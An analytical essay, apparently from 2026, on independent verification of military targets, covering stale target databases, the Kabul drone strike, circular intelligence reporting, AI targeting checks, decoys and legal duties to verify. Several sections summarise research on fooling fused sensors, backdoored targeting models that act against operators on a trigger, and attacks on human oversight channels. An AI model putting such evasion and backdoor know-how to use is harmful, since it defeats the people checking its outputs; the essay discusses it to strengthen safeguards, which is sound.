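A command shouldn't have a target vetted again unless somebody has observed a significant change in its function. This saves work, but changes at an unwatched site will go unnoticed. As a safeguard, each command limits how old the intelligence on a target may be, and a target whose intelligence is older has to come off the list. To be useful, this limit must count from the last time somebody observed the site, but the date on a descriptive remark in the database only shows when somebody created or revised it. An analyst who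 reworded an eight-year-old description yesterday would give it yesterday's date without having looked at the building.

Specialists may also recheck the aimpoint, the exact spot that a weapon should hit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend doing this every five years, using current images to check what the building is and whether it is still in use, but commands set their own schedules.

### No-strike lists

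The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since revised, requires regional commands to keep their no-strike lists in the target database. Staff can start a list by searching the database for codes that mark protected functions, such as 43420 for a medical clinic. A clinic still coded as a barracks won't appear in the results.

Whenever a target list or no-strike list changes, the command must compare it with the others. This comparison can reveal only sites that appear on both kinds of list. The DIA also looks for wrong codes and coordinates, but an analyst needs outside information to know that a barracks code is wrong.

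Outside nominations can supply that information. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a department-wide instruction, calls for processes that let aid organizations, civil society groups and allies nominate sites. The office responsible for the database record must approve each nomination, but a command may add an unverified site immediately to protect it. If an aid group nominated the clinic, the command would have independent evidence, provided somebody compared the lists by location. A search for matching identification numbers could miss the clinic, because its new record might have a different number from the old barracks record.

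The same 2015 rules come close to requiring an automatic fresh look. Before a strike, analysts estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings, using images that should be no more than 90 days old. A commander can waive that limit and allow images up to 180 days old if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed.

The analyst's task is to find out what stands around the target, not primarily to identify the target itself, and the 2015 edition reworded the first question in the procedure to reflect this. An analyst would probably notice a clinic next to the target, but might accept an incorrect label if the clinic were the target. A command could fix this with little extra work by having the analyst record what the target building appears to be before seeing its label, since the recent picture would already be on the screen.

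### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, American drone crews in Kabul were looking for a white Toyota Corolla. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and according to intelligence reports, the next attackers might use such a car. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Centcom, said that September that the crews had followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. They then killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, including seven children. According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the crews had mistaken the water jugs he loaded into the car for explosives.

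Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, announced his findings that November. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The strike team had also missed a child whom the video showed at the site two minutes before the launch. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he weighed the evidence.

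Eight hours of video provides little evidence of whether a driver is a bomber or an aid worker if most of what it shows is equally likely either way. Either might make several stops and load heavy containers, and white Corollas are common in Kabul. If the crews had been able to compare the car's stops with a list of aid organizations' offices, one match might have been stronger evidence than several more hours of video.

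Said recommended assigning people to strike teams to question the teams' conclusions. The Pentagon went further in 2022 with its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which created civilian-harm officers at the commands, teams to inform commanders about the civilian environment, and red teams to help avoid mistaken identifications. The Pentagon had filled nearly all of 166 new positions by the time CIVIC (2024), an organization that works to protect civilians in conflict, reviewed the reforms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams before the Minab strike.

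A civilian-harm team's work is independent only if its members collect some of their information about a site themselves. If they copied the civilian sites from the no-strike list, their map would also omit any clinic missing from that list. Aid groups, local officials and new footage would be better starting points.

### Red teams

A red team tries to show that a plan or conclusion is wrong. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction requires commands to have processes that make misidentification less likely, and gives red teaming as an example. It also makes the Army responsible for a school that trains red teams. It doesn't require a red team to examine every target.

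In Kabul, a red team could have listed innocent reasons for loading containers into a car and asked whose building the driver had visited. This might have made the strike team less confident, but it wouldn't have established who the driver was, because both teams would have been watching the same video. To find out, the red team would also have needed another source of information, such as a different camera angle or a call to an aid organization.

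A good red team could argue that the case in the barracks file is weak because the entry is eight years old and the footage was shot at dawn. To learn more, the team needs the authority to pause the proposal and order a fresh observation. If it can only write objections, they may never reach a commander, as happened with the analyst's remark about Minab.

Red teams can also test a model before anyone uses it. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defense analyst Branko Ruzic, argues that such teams must be able to block a model from entering service. Ruzic writes that program managers can currently acknowledge a red team's findings and still proceed by declaring the risk acceptable. Just Security proposes a more specific test, which a model would fail if it recommended striking a site marked with a protected emblem such as the red cross.

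That test would be worth running, and it is much easier than reviewing every target. It would help at the clinic only if the clinic had a visible emblem. Model tests also can't show which database entries are out of date, so a command would still need someone to challenge individual targets.

### Public maps and business listings

Anyone with a building's coordinates can look it up on a public map, but no office is assigned to do so for every target. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction mentions public sources when it explains how to assess civilian harm after an attack, but not in its procedures for planning operations. Under those rules, an investigator could be expected to consult a school's website after a strike even though nobody was required to look for it beforehand.

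Public sources usually have a different origin from the target database. A clinic's owner might add it to a map, or patients might review it. A recent review that describes the waiting room is good evidence that the building is in use, while an undated map label may be as old as the barracks entry.

Several listings may also come from one source, because online directories copy from each other. If five directories give the same misspelled name and disconnected telephone number, the reviewer should probably count them as one source. Public satellite images can also overlap with the military's own evidence, since an agency may have bought the same picture.

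An empty search result is weak evidence of absence, especially in towns where few businesses appear online. If maps show only 30 percent of a region's clinics, a search that finds none lowers the odds that one is there by less than a third.

### How one source comes to look like several

Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and so seems independently confirmed. Suppose an informant tells one agency that soldiers use a building. That agency informs an ally, the ally mentions it in a report to a second agency, and an analyst finds all three documents. The two later documents only repeat the informant's claim, so they should not make the analyst more confident. Similarly, a threat assessment that software computes from a camera's label should not make the analyst more confident that the label is correct.

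Repetition can spread a false claim widely, as it did with the story told by the Iraqi source known as Curveball. He was a chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and said he had worked on mobile factories for biological weapons. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up and had supplied virtually all of the American intelligence on the factories.

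Each report looked like a new document, but they all came from one man. German intelligence wouldn't give American officers direct access to him, and only one American official is known to have met him before the war. Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of one site. Analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception instead of doubting him.

Other sources also seemed to support his story. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about four human sources on the factories. One of the others was a defector an Iraqi exile group had introduced to the DIA. In May 2002 the DIA had issued a notice that this man was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report. Analysts began using the report again within months, and it ended up in Powell's speech.

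An agency can expose the repetition by recording where each claim came from and keeping that record with the claim when it is shared. For the barracks, the record would show who saw the soldiers, when, and who questioned the witness. An analyst can then group the documents by origin. Almost 100 documents about mobile factories would have formed one group, and the three documents about the barracks another. A warning that a source is unreliable should appear on every document in that source's group, including copies other agencies already hold.

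Agencies hide their sources' names for good reason, but this makes it harder to group reports by source. One agency may describe a source as "an engineer" while another describes the same person as "a recent defector". Agencies could use a shared code that identifies each person without revealing a name, though some might still refuse to share it for their most sensitive sources.

The vetting rule about abstaining doesn't fully solve this problem. An agency might count a report as its own intelligence because its staff wrote it, even if another service interviewed the source. The DIA's staff, for example, wrote up Curveball's claims from interviews that another service had done. It would be better to ask which agencies have questioned the source or observed the site themselves.

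Recording where a claim came from also can't show that a witness is lying. If the documents had made clear that the story came from one man whom the Americans couldn't question, the wall in the images might have counted for more, but somebody would still have had to take it seriously.

### When is a machine check independent?

A machine check is independent of a proposal when it relies on evidence about the site that the proposal didn't use and that comes from a different source from the proposal's evidence.

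A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the review function Palantir added to Maven after Minab looks for factors that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person also said it had already caught some anomalies. There is no public data on how many errors it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

If the function reads only the original file, it is a same-chain check. It might take only seconds to detect play markings beside the words "naval facility", but it would miss an error that left no trace in the file.

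The function would be partly independent if it also read records that weren't used in the original proposal. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. Connecting them could show a reviewer an analyst's forgotten remark. When the records conflict, the software should keep both versions and show the conflict. If it copied "barracks" from the target database into the other databases, a later search would find the label in three places, and the copies could be mistaken for confirmation.

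Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This check would use outside evidence but the same coordinates as the strike, so staff should enter the exact point where the weapon is meant to land. A search for the target's name might find the right building even if the weapon is aimed somewhere else.

The wording of the instruction to the software also affects how independent the check is. An AI model asked to "confirm that this is a barracks" may look for soldiers and overlook a pharmacy sign. Giving the model only the coordinates and asking "what is here?" leaves it less opportunity to repeat the label. An answer the model gives from memory, without opening a map or another source, doesn't check the site.

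Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and that public maps show 12 of them. Suppose the maps also wrongly show something civilian at 3 percent of the other 980 sites, or about 29. The software would flag 41 targets, of which 12 would be real errors. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare images of each flagged target, checking all 41 would take about 20 hours of work, which several people could finish in a morning.

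The other eight civilian sites would pass without a warning. A reviewer who knows the check finds 60 percent of errors can still be cautious about them, but one who sees only a green mark may assume somebody has verified the site. The display should therefore show "no public listing found" and the date of the search. Small Wars Journal similarly recommends showing operators which sources contributed to a result and when the sensors last updated.

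### Auditing the barracks check

You can find out what two checks share by listing everything each one depends on, as Rovai did with the satellite catalogues. Suppose the staff plan two checks on the barracks. They will film the building again at mid-morning and give the video to an analyst who hasn't seen the label, and they will search the health ministry's register for a clinic at that location.

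| Source | Proposal | New video | Register search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's report from eight years ago | Yes | No | No |
| "Barracks" label | Yes | No, if the staff hide it | No |
| Dawn footage | Yes | No | No |
| Image-recognition model | Yes | No | No |
| Building's coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mapping software | Yes | Yes | Yes, to place the clinic's address |
| Type of camera | Yes | Yes | No |
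| Definition of a military building | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ministry's record of clinics | No | No | Yes |

The two checks avoid the outdated label, which is the most important thing for them to avoid. They still share four things with the proposal, and the staff can check each of those against the world:

- For the coordinates, somebody compares the building's outline and the nearest crossroads in the new video with a map from another source. They also make sure that the drone filmed the same point that the weapon would hit.
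- To test the mapping software, they enter the addresses of several landmarks whose positions surveyors have measured. The markers should fall on the landmarks.
- The camera needs a test on buildings whose use is known. A drone films a working clinic and an occupied barracks elsewhere in the region, and the analyst tries to tell them apart without any labels.
- For the definition, the staff apply it to sites that people have visited, including clinics with guards. If it classifies a guarded clinic as military, the definition needs to change.

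An error in shared mapping software can hide a clinic that the register lists correctly. Suppose a register search finds no clinic at the coordinates, which seems to support the "barracks" label. The staff then test the software on that street, and it places a known pharmacy 60 meters too far north. They search again within 100 meters and find the clinic, whose address the software had also misplaced.

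The staff don't have to repeat the entire audit for every target. They can test the camera and the definition once, then again when either changes. They need to test the mapping software in each area, since an error may affect only a few streets. For each target, they still have to trace where the label came from and make sure the second analyst hasn't seen it.

A list like this omits any dependence that nobody knows about. One way to look for them is to take clinics that somebody has visited, falsely record them as barracks, and run the whole procedure. If both checks often miss the same clinics, they probably share a dependence that isn't listed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 rules prohibit test target lists in the live database but allow them on a local exercise server. That prevents a false entry from becoming a real target, but the test then can't reveal faults that exist only in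 the live system.

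## Can an adversary deceive both channels at once?

An adversary can deceive both channels at once by building something that passes each channel's checks or by corrupting a source that both use. Tests on ordinary errors can't rule this out, because those errors arise by chance, while an adversary chooses which errors to cause.

### Why independence in testing may not last

Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each mistake one decoy design in ten for a real aircraft, and their mistakes are unrelated. One design in 100 will then fool both. An adversary who can try 300 designs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that fools both, and can then build a thousand copies of that design, all of which will pass both checks.

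The earlier formula for errors that pass both stages, E[b·t], multiplies the chain's error rate by the check's miss rate and averages over cases according to how often they occur. An adversary can choose the case x, so the number that matters becomes

max b(x)·t(x), over the cases x that the adversary can afford to create

A check that usually does best where the chain struggles has a low average, but its maximum can still be close to 1.

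An adversary needs some knowledge of the sensors to find the worst case. One who can't test against them has to guess, or deploy several designs and see which ones draw fire.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Armies deceived several channels at once long before AI. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) recounts how the Allies in the Second World War combined inflatable tanks with false communications and double agents to persuade Germany that the invasion of France would come at Calais. A German analyst who compared aerial photographs with agents' reports could have found that they agreed.

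Russia now buys inflatable jets, tanks and air defense systems from Chinese manufacturers, and some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. Certain models imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, according to manufacturers' promotional material cited in TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*. Ukraine uses similar decoys. Forces News describes inflatable vehicles with a built-in heat source, and Kyiv Post reports that decoys from the company Inflatech have thermal, infrared and radar signatures close to those of real equipment.

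According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*, simple wood and canvas models can fool reconnaissance drones, but modern imaging easily exposes them. Euromaidan Press' *The Times* reports that Russian drones and satellites can distinguish traditional inflatables from real equipment. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys can still work, even against an advanced opponent, because the opponent's signals face interference and its processing power is limited.

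A decoy that imitates a jet's heat makes the heat sensor less useful without damaging it. Suppose 90 percent of real jets at an airfield are warm, compared with 5 percent of decoys. A warm reading then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of a real jet. If the decoys' owner adds heaters so that half of them are warm, the ratio falls to 1.8. A reviewer who still relies on the old figure will be far too confident that a warm object is a real jet.

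In January 2026, a Russian drone struck what seemed to be a Ukrainian F-16 at an air base about 200 kilometers from the front. According to Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026), it was a decoy, recognizable as one by its appearance in the drone's video. A more careful look at the same video might therefore have been enough to prevent the mistake. The strike alone doesn't show whether software, a person or both made the mistake.

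Some newer tricks seem to be aimed at AI. Russia has painted stripes on military trucks to stop machine-vision models from recognizing them, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The laboratory's Todd Humphreys explains that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. A person would probably still recognize a striped truck, so a human reviewer could be a good check on the model. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, probably meant to distract drones that identify targets themselves, but notes that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

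These reports are good evidence that both armies use decoys and that Russia is trying to mislead AI recognition. None of them measures how often an AI system mistook a decoy for a real target or missed a disguised one.

### False signals and altered records

Two drones may carry different cameras but find their positions from the same satellite navigation signals. If an adversary broadcasts false signals, both drones could film the wrong building, and their pictures would agree. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors, includes false satellite signals among the ways to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. Comparing the pictures with landmarks on a separate map could reveal the shift. A false identity signal can have a similar effect, since a stolen IFF code could lead every battery that accepts it to mistake an enemy for a friend.

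An adversary can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a targeting model can learn subtly wrong behavior from corrupted training data, and that a model might behave normally in tests but act against its operators when a particular condition triggers it. In some of the experiments that Khan and colleagues survey, the trigger was an ordinary object such as a traffic cone. If two companies train on the same corrupted dataset, their models may share the trigger. Planting known errors among real cases wouldn't reveal it unless one of those cases contained the trigger.

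Changing a record may be simpler, because a single false entry in the target database misleads every check that reads it. A check that avoids the database can rely on a source the enemy controls. The health ministry's register in the barracks example is independent of the targeting chain, but the ministry may belong to the enemy's government, which could list a barracks as a clinic. Almost all of the register's entries may still be genuine, so the reviewer can't ignore a match. A copy from before the war would be harder to falsify with current targets in mind, but it would omit any clinic that has opened since.

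### Can one object mislead several sensors?

Much of the published research on deceiving several sensors concerns self-driving cars. These cars combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers often assume that if an attack misleads one sensor, another will still be right.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues altered the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that software combining camera and LiDAR data wouldn't detect them. In tests with three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, more than 91 percent of attempts succeeded. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the software. When they tried the objects on a different algorithm, about 75 percent of attempts still succeeded.

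Cao and colleagues also printed some of the objects. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature setup both sensors missed an object at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. In a simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. These results are five years old, and newer software might do better, but *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes later work in which one type of object misled LiDAR, camera and radar together.

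Adding an infrared camera to an ordinary one doesn't guarantee that a deception will be caught. In *CDUPatch* (2025), a car carrying an adversarial patch went undetected in both visible and infrared images. The patch also misled models it wasn't designed against, although its effect varied with physical conditions. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) notes that patterns made only for visible light fail in infrared, and that earlier patches for both kinds of sensor were conspicuous. A person looking at the image might therefore notice something odd that both models had missed. The paper proposes a less conspicuous attack, which would make that human check less reliable.

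An attack can also make two sensors register something that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes. The software detected 176 of 200 false vehicles and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall. The researchers edited the data directly rather than deceiving real sensors, which would be much harder because both signals would have to match in place and time. The detection rate doesn't show how much the false camera image contributed, since false LiDAR data can create phantom objects without it.

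An adversary may not need to deceive both sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five algorithms that combine a camera with radar. They disturbed one sensor at a time, with eight kinds of disturbance for the camera and three for the radar. The table shows some of the results for three of the algorithms, two that detect objects and one that estimates distance.

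| Disturbance | Detection score, RADIANT | Detection score, CRN | Distance error, Cam&mmWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate vertical blur in the camera image | Down 25% | Down 24% | Up 392% |
| 70% of radar points missing | Down 3% | Down 3% | Up 3% |
| False radar points added, equal to 50% of the real ones | Down 2% | Down 7% | Up 2% |

The radar barely affected these results because the algorithms rely mainly on the camera. Zhou and colleagues explain that detection software commonly finds possible objects in the camera image, then keeps only the radar readings that match them. If blur hides a truck from the camera, such software may discard the truck's radar readings. The camera image therefore determines which radar readings the software uses, even though the two sensors are physically separate. Showing the unmatched radar readings separately on a targeting display would avoid this problem.

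The blur in this study was general interference, not an attempt to produce a particular false label, and the researchers didn't disturb both sensors at once. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025 and found that only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. They also found that researchers who fool a single sensor often recommend adding another without testing whether that would help.

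### Comparing the sensors' answers

Software can compare the sensors' outputs and warn a person when they conflict. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines mirrors that make a LiDAR detect objects that aren't there. The test vehicle also carried a thermal camera, because one pointed at a phantom car would show only the background's temperature.

They warn, however, that a simple comparison can discard real detections. In the dark, an ordinary camera may miss an obstacle that the LiDAR detects correctly. If the software rejects everything that only one sensor detects, it will reject that obstacle too. To avoid this, it needs to account for when each sensor can be expected to work.

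Comparing two sensors works against an adversary who has misled only one of them. It doesn't help if both give the same false answer, as in Khan and Hasan's experiment, and a reviewer who sees the sensors agree may then become more confident in that answer.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that most defenses against LiDAR attacks are part of the software that interprets the sensor data, and are designed on the assumption that they will usually work. The paper examines whether a car's safety controller can keep the car safe when those defenses fail. In targeting, a reviewer can often hold fire, which is a safer fallback than a moving car usually has.

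### When the second channel becomes the target

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding human oversight gives attackers something new to attack. They might steal a reviewer's login, cut the reviewer off from the system, or bribe or threaten them. An independent channel adds a target in the same way, and its effect also depends on what the adversary wants.

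Suppose a staff strikes only if both channels indicate a military target, and an adversary can mislead each one 30 percent of the time, independently. To draw a strike onto a decoy, the adversary must mislead both channels, which works 9 percent of the time. To protect a real missile launcher, the adversary needs to mislead only one of them, which works 51 percent of the time. With a single channel, both figures would be 30 percent. Adding the second channel makes it harder to draw a strike onto a decoy but easier to hide a real launcher.

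An adversary can also flood the second channel with false alarms. In the earlier example, a search of public maps flagged 41 of 1,000 proposed targets, 12 of which really were civilian sites. Suppose the adversary adds false civilian listings at 200 other military sites on the list. The search now flags 241 targets, and checking them takes about 120 hours instead of 20. Only 5 percent of the flags are correct, down from 29 percent. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss every flag, and the 12 civilian sites would then lose the protection the search gave them. The staff could give less weight to listings that appeared after the war began, but that would also discount the new listings of real clinics that moved during the war.

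Wasting the other side's time is already one purpose of decoys in Ukraine. El Español reports that Russia's inflatables are meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to verify each target and fire precision weapons at false ones. Russia also sends decoy drones among armed ones. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reports that by late 2024 decoys made up most of an incoming swarm, but radar couldn't tell them from armed drones, so Ukraine had to try to stop every drone.

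### Protecting the channel

Separate access means nobody can change both channels with the same account. If one administrator can edit the target database and the saved copy of the clinic register, an intruder needs only that person's password. Using different administrators and networks makes this harder, but the administrators may still answer to the same commander. In Ditz and colleagues' model of an oversight system, access by superiors is one of the three ways in, along with user and reviewer logins. Separate access also doesn't protect against decoys such as inflatable jets, because using one doesn't require a password.

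Buying the channels from separate suppliers can keep one corrupted software update from affecting both. But suppliers may share components or training data, and the objects that Cao and colleagues designed to deceive one algorithm usually also deceived another. A staff would need to ask each supplier where its data and components came from, and some suppliers may not know.

Authentication with a digital signature lets the reviewer check which device or person sent a file and whether anyone has changed it since it was signed. This would help against someone who tries to replace a drone's video during transmission, but the drone's camera can also validly sign a real picture of a fake jet, and an informant can sign a false report. If an adversary steals the signing key, forged reports will pass the check, and reviewers may trust them more than unsigned ones.

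Unpredictable checks make it harder to prepare a decoy for a particular sensor. Suppose a fake jet fools a camera, a heat sensor and a radar, but a day of drone surveillance would show that nobody services it. Staff who always use the heat sensor would never discover the fake. Choosing one of the four checks at random would expose it a quarter of the time, and choosing two would do so half the time. However, a random choice may select a sensor that works badly in that day's weather, and a day of surveillance is impossible when the target may leave within minutes. The decoy's owner could also send people to pretend to service it. Some decoys already imitate activity, such as the Inflatech models that Kyiv Post describes, which move under radio control.

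A command could test how well these protections work together by giving a team a budget and full details of both channels, then asking it to get decoys and false records past them on a test range. This would come closer to measuring the adversary's best option than planting random errors does. The team's failure would be only limited reassurance, because a real adversary might have more money, more time or a better idea.

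## When is a second channel required, and when is it worth the delay?

None of the treaties and policies described here expressly requires a reviewer to have evidence from outside the targeting chain. But the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and when the target is a building, gathering new evidence will often be feasible. Whether that evidence is worth the delay depends on how likely the proposal is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what happens in the meantime.

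### The duty to verify

The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't one, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school or home, for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

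The presumption would do little for the clinic in the barracks example, because nothing in the file raises doubt. The duty to verify is more useful there, since it applies before anyone is suspicious.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states use nearly the same definition. Commanders can therefore take time pressure and danger to their own troops into account. Britain also declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them". That wording protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it also makes it hard to excuse a commander who relied on a single source when a second was available within minutes.

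Few international bodies have applied the test to real strikes. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It called the duty "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets, but they have some discretion over which means. The committee advised against investigating the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior leaders wrong information from another agency.

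The committee was considering whether to prosecute individuals, but a state can fail in its duty even if nobody in the chain committed a crime. One agency's outdated record may therefore excuse the people who relied on it without excusing the state. In 2004, the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia held Eritrea liable for bombs that fell around a school in the town of Mekele. The commission didn't think Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but found that it hadn't taken all feasible precautions.

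Eritrea wasn't a party to the Protocol, so the commission applied Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. This matters for automated targeting because the United States, Israel and Iran aren't parties either. Just Security argues that American testing of targeting algorithms falls short of both Article 57 and the corresponding customary law. Only the customary rule binds the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The American government accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

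These rules don't set a number of sources, but they can require an independent one in a particular case. Suppose the staff could film the barracks again at mid-morning without losing the target or endangering the aircraft, and the new video might change the decision. They haven't done everything feasible until they film it. Rereading the file isn't a substitute if it can't reveal the likely error. The UN mission applied this kind of test to a real strike when it found that the United States hadn't taken every feasible step at Minab.

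### What military policies ask for

American policy focuses on the reviewer's role and does not specify what evidence the reviewer should have. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of early September for a new version, but none had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article relaying The Washington Post. The 2023 version therefore still applied. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators in May that the framework "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expects policy to recognize different levels of risk and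 to change more often.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closer to the subject. The Pentagon hasn't released it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also suggests that AI could compare target data "from multiple platforms to corroborate veracity". This could provide an independent check if one platform has filmed the patients at the clinic and another supplied the old label. But the wording also covers two platforms that took the label from the same database, and their agreement could produce false confidence.

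The same doctrine describes a move toward systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true because the official described present practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But a person who only monitors has to notice an error in time to interrupt the action, which is harder than withholding approval.

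The U.S. rule that comes closest to requiring a new observation is the 90-day age limit on images used for collateral damage estimates. The limit is meant to help analysts assess what surrounds the target.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how defense teams should manage AI risks throughout a system's life. Under NATO's 2021 principles, AI should be lawful, traceable, reliable and governable, and people should be responsible for its use. An officer who approves the barracks strike after reading a confidence score and following a link to the database entry could satisfy the wording of all these policies and still have no way to discover the clinic.

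Negotiators in Geneva nearly adopted a more specific rule. A draft UN text on autonomous weapons would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also draws on The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had this provision removed in early September 2026, along with a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. As reported, the deleted provision required only a human check.

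In November, the treaty conference that oversees those talks gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its standard for AI that advises commanders again concerns the person's role. Since 2019, it has asked that people keep control and judgment over decisions with serious consequences for human life.

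A military also has to buy software that makes such checks possible. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. It finds steady support for cybersecurity, but weak or missing direction on training-data governance and on tracing how a model came to behave as it does. Much of the guidance on data origins and human oversight is in supplementary documents, which individual offices interpret differently. If the contract for a targeting platform doesn't require it to record the origin of each label, a reviewer may later be unable to tell whether two apparently separate sources share an origin.

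### The hearing of September 16

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't pass bills on to the full House, took up the reviewer's position in September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance, and an ethics center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

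A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defense officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

The most detailed legislative text is a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, before the hearing. It includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, supply adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

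The bill as described doesn't require an independent channel, but two of its provisions would make one easier to design. Investigators could use the records of target selection to trace which sources a proposal and its check shared. The repository could supply real examples of wrong proposals, which a staff needs to measure how often a check misses the errors the chain actually makes. Much depends on the Pentagon's operational test office, which the bill puts in charge of testing. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

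Just Security also proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to report when a targeting algorithm played a part in an incident that harmed civilians, even if the algorithm only advised. It also calls for regional commanders to certify, before using a system, that someone has validated it for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area.

### What a second channel costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a second channel, and how much it matters varies widely by target. Michael told senators that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it releases decoys. By contrast, a strike on a barracks that has been in a database for eight years can usually wait a day.

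Sensors are scarce too, because a drone checking one building isn't watching another. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the sites well. Suppose a staff has 40 spare flights for the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example, in which 50 hard cases contained 20 of the 29.5 wrong proposals. Forty sites chosen at random would include about 1.2 wrong proposals, while 40 of the hard cases would include 16.

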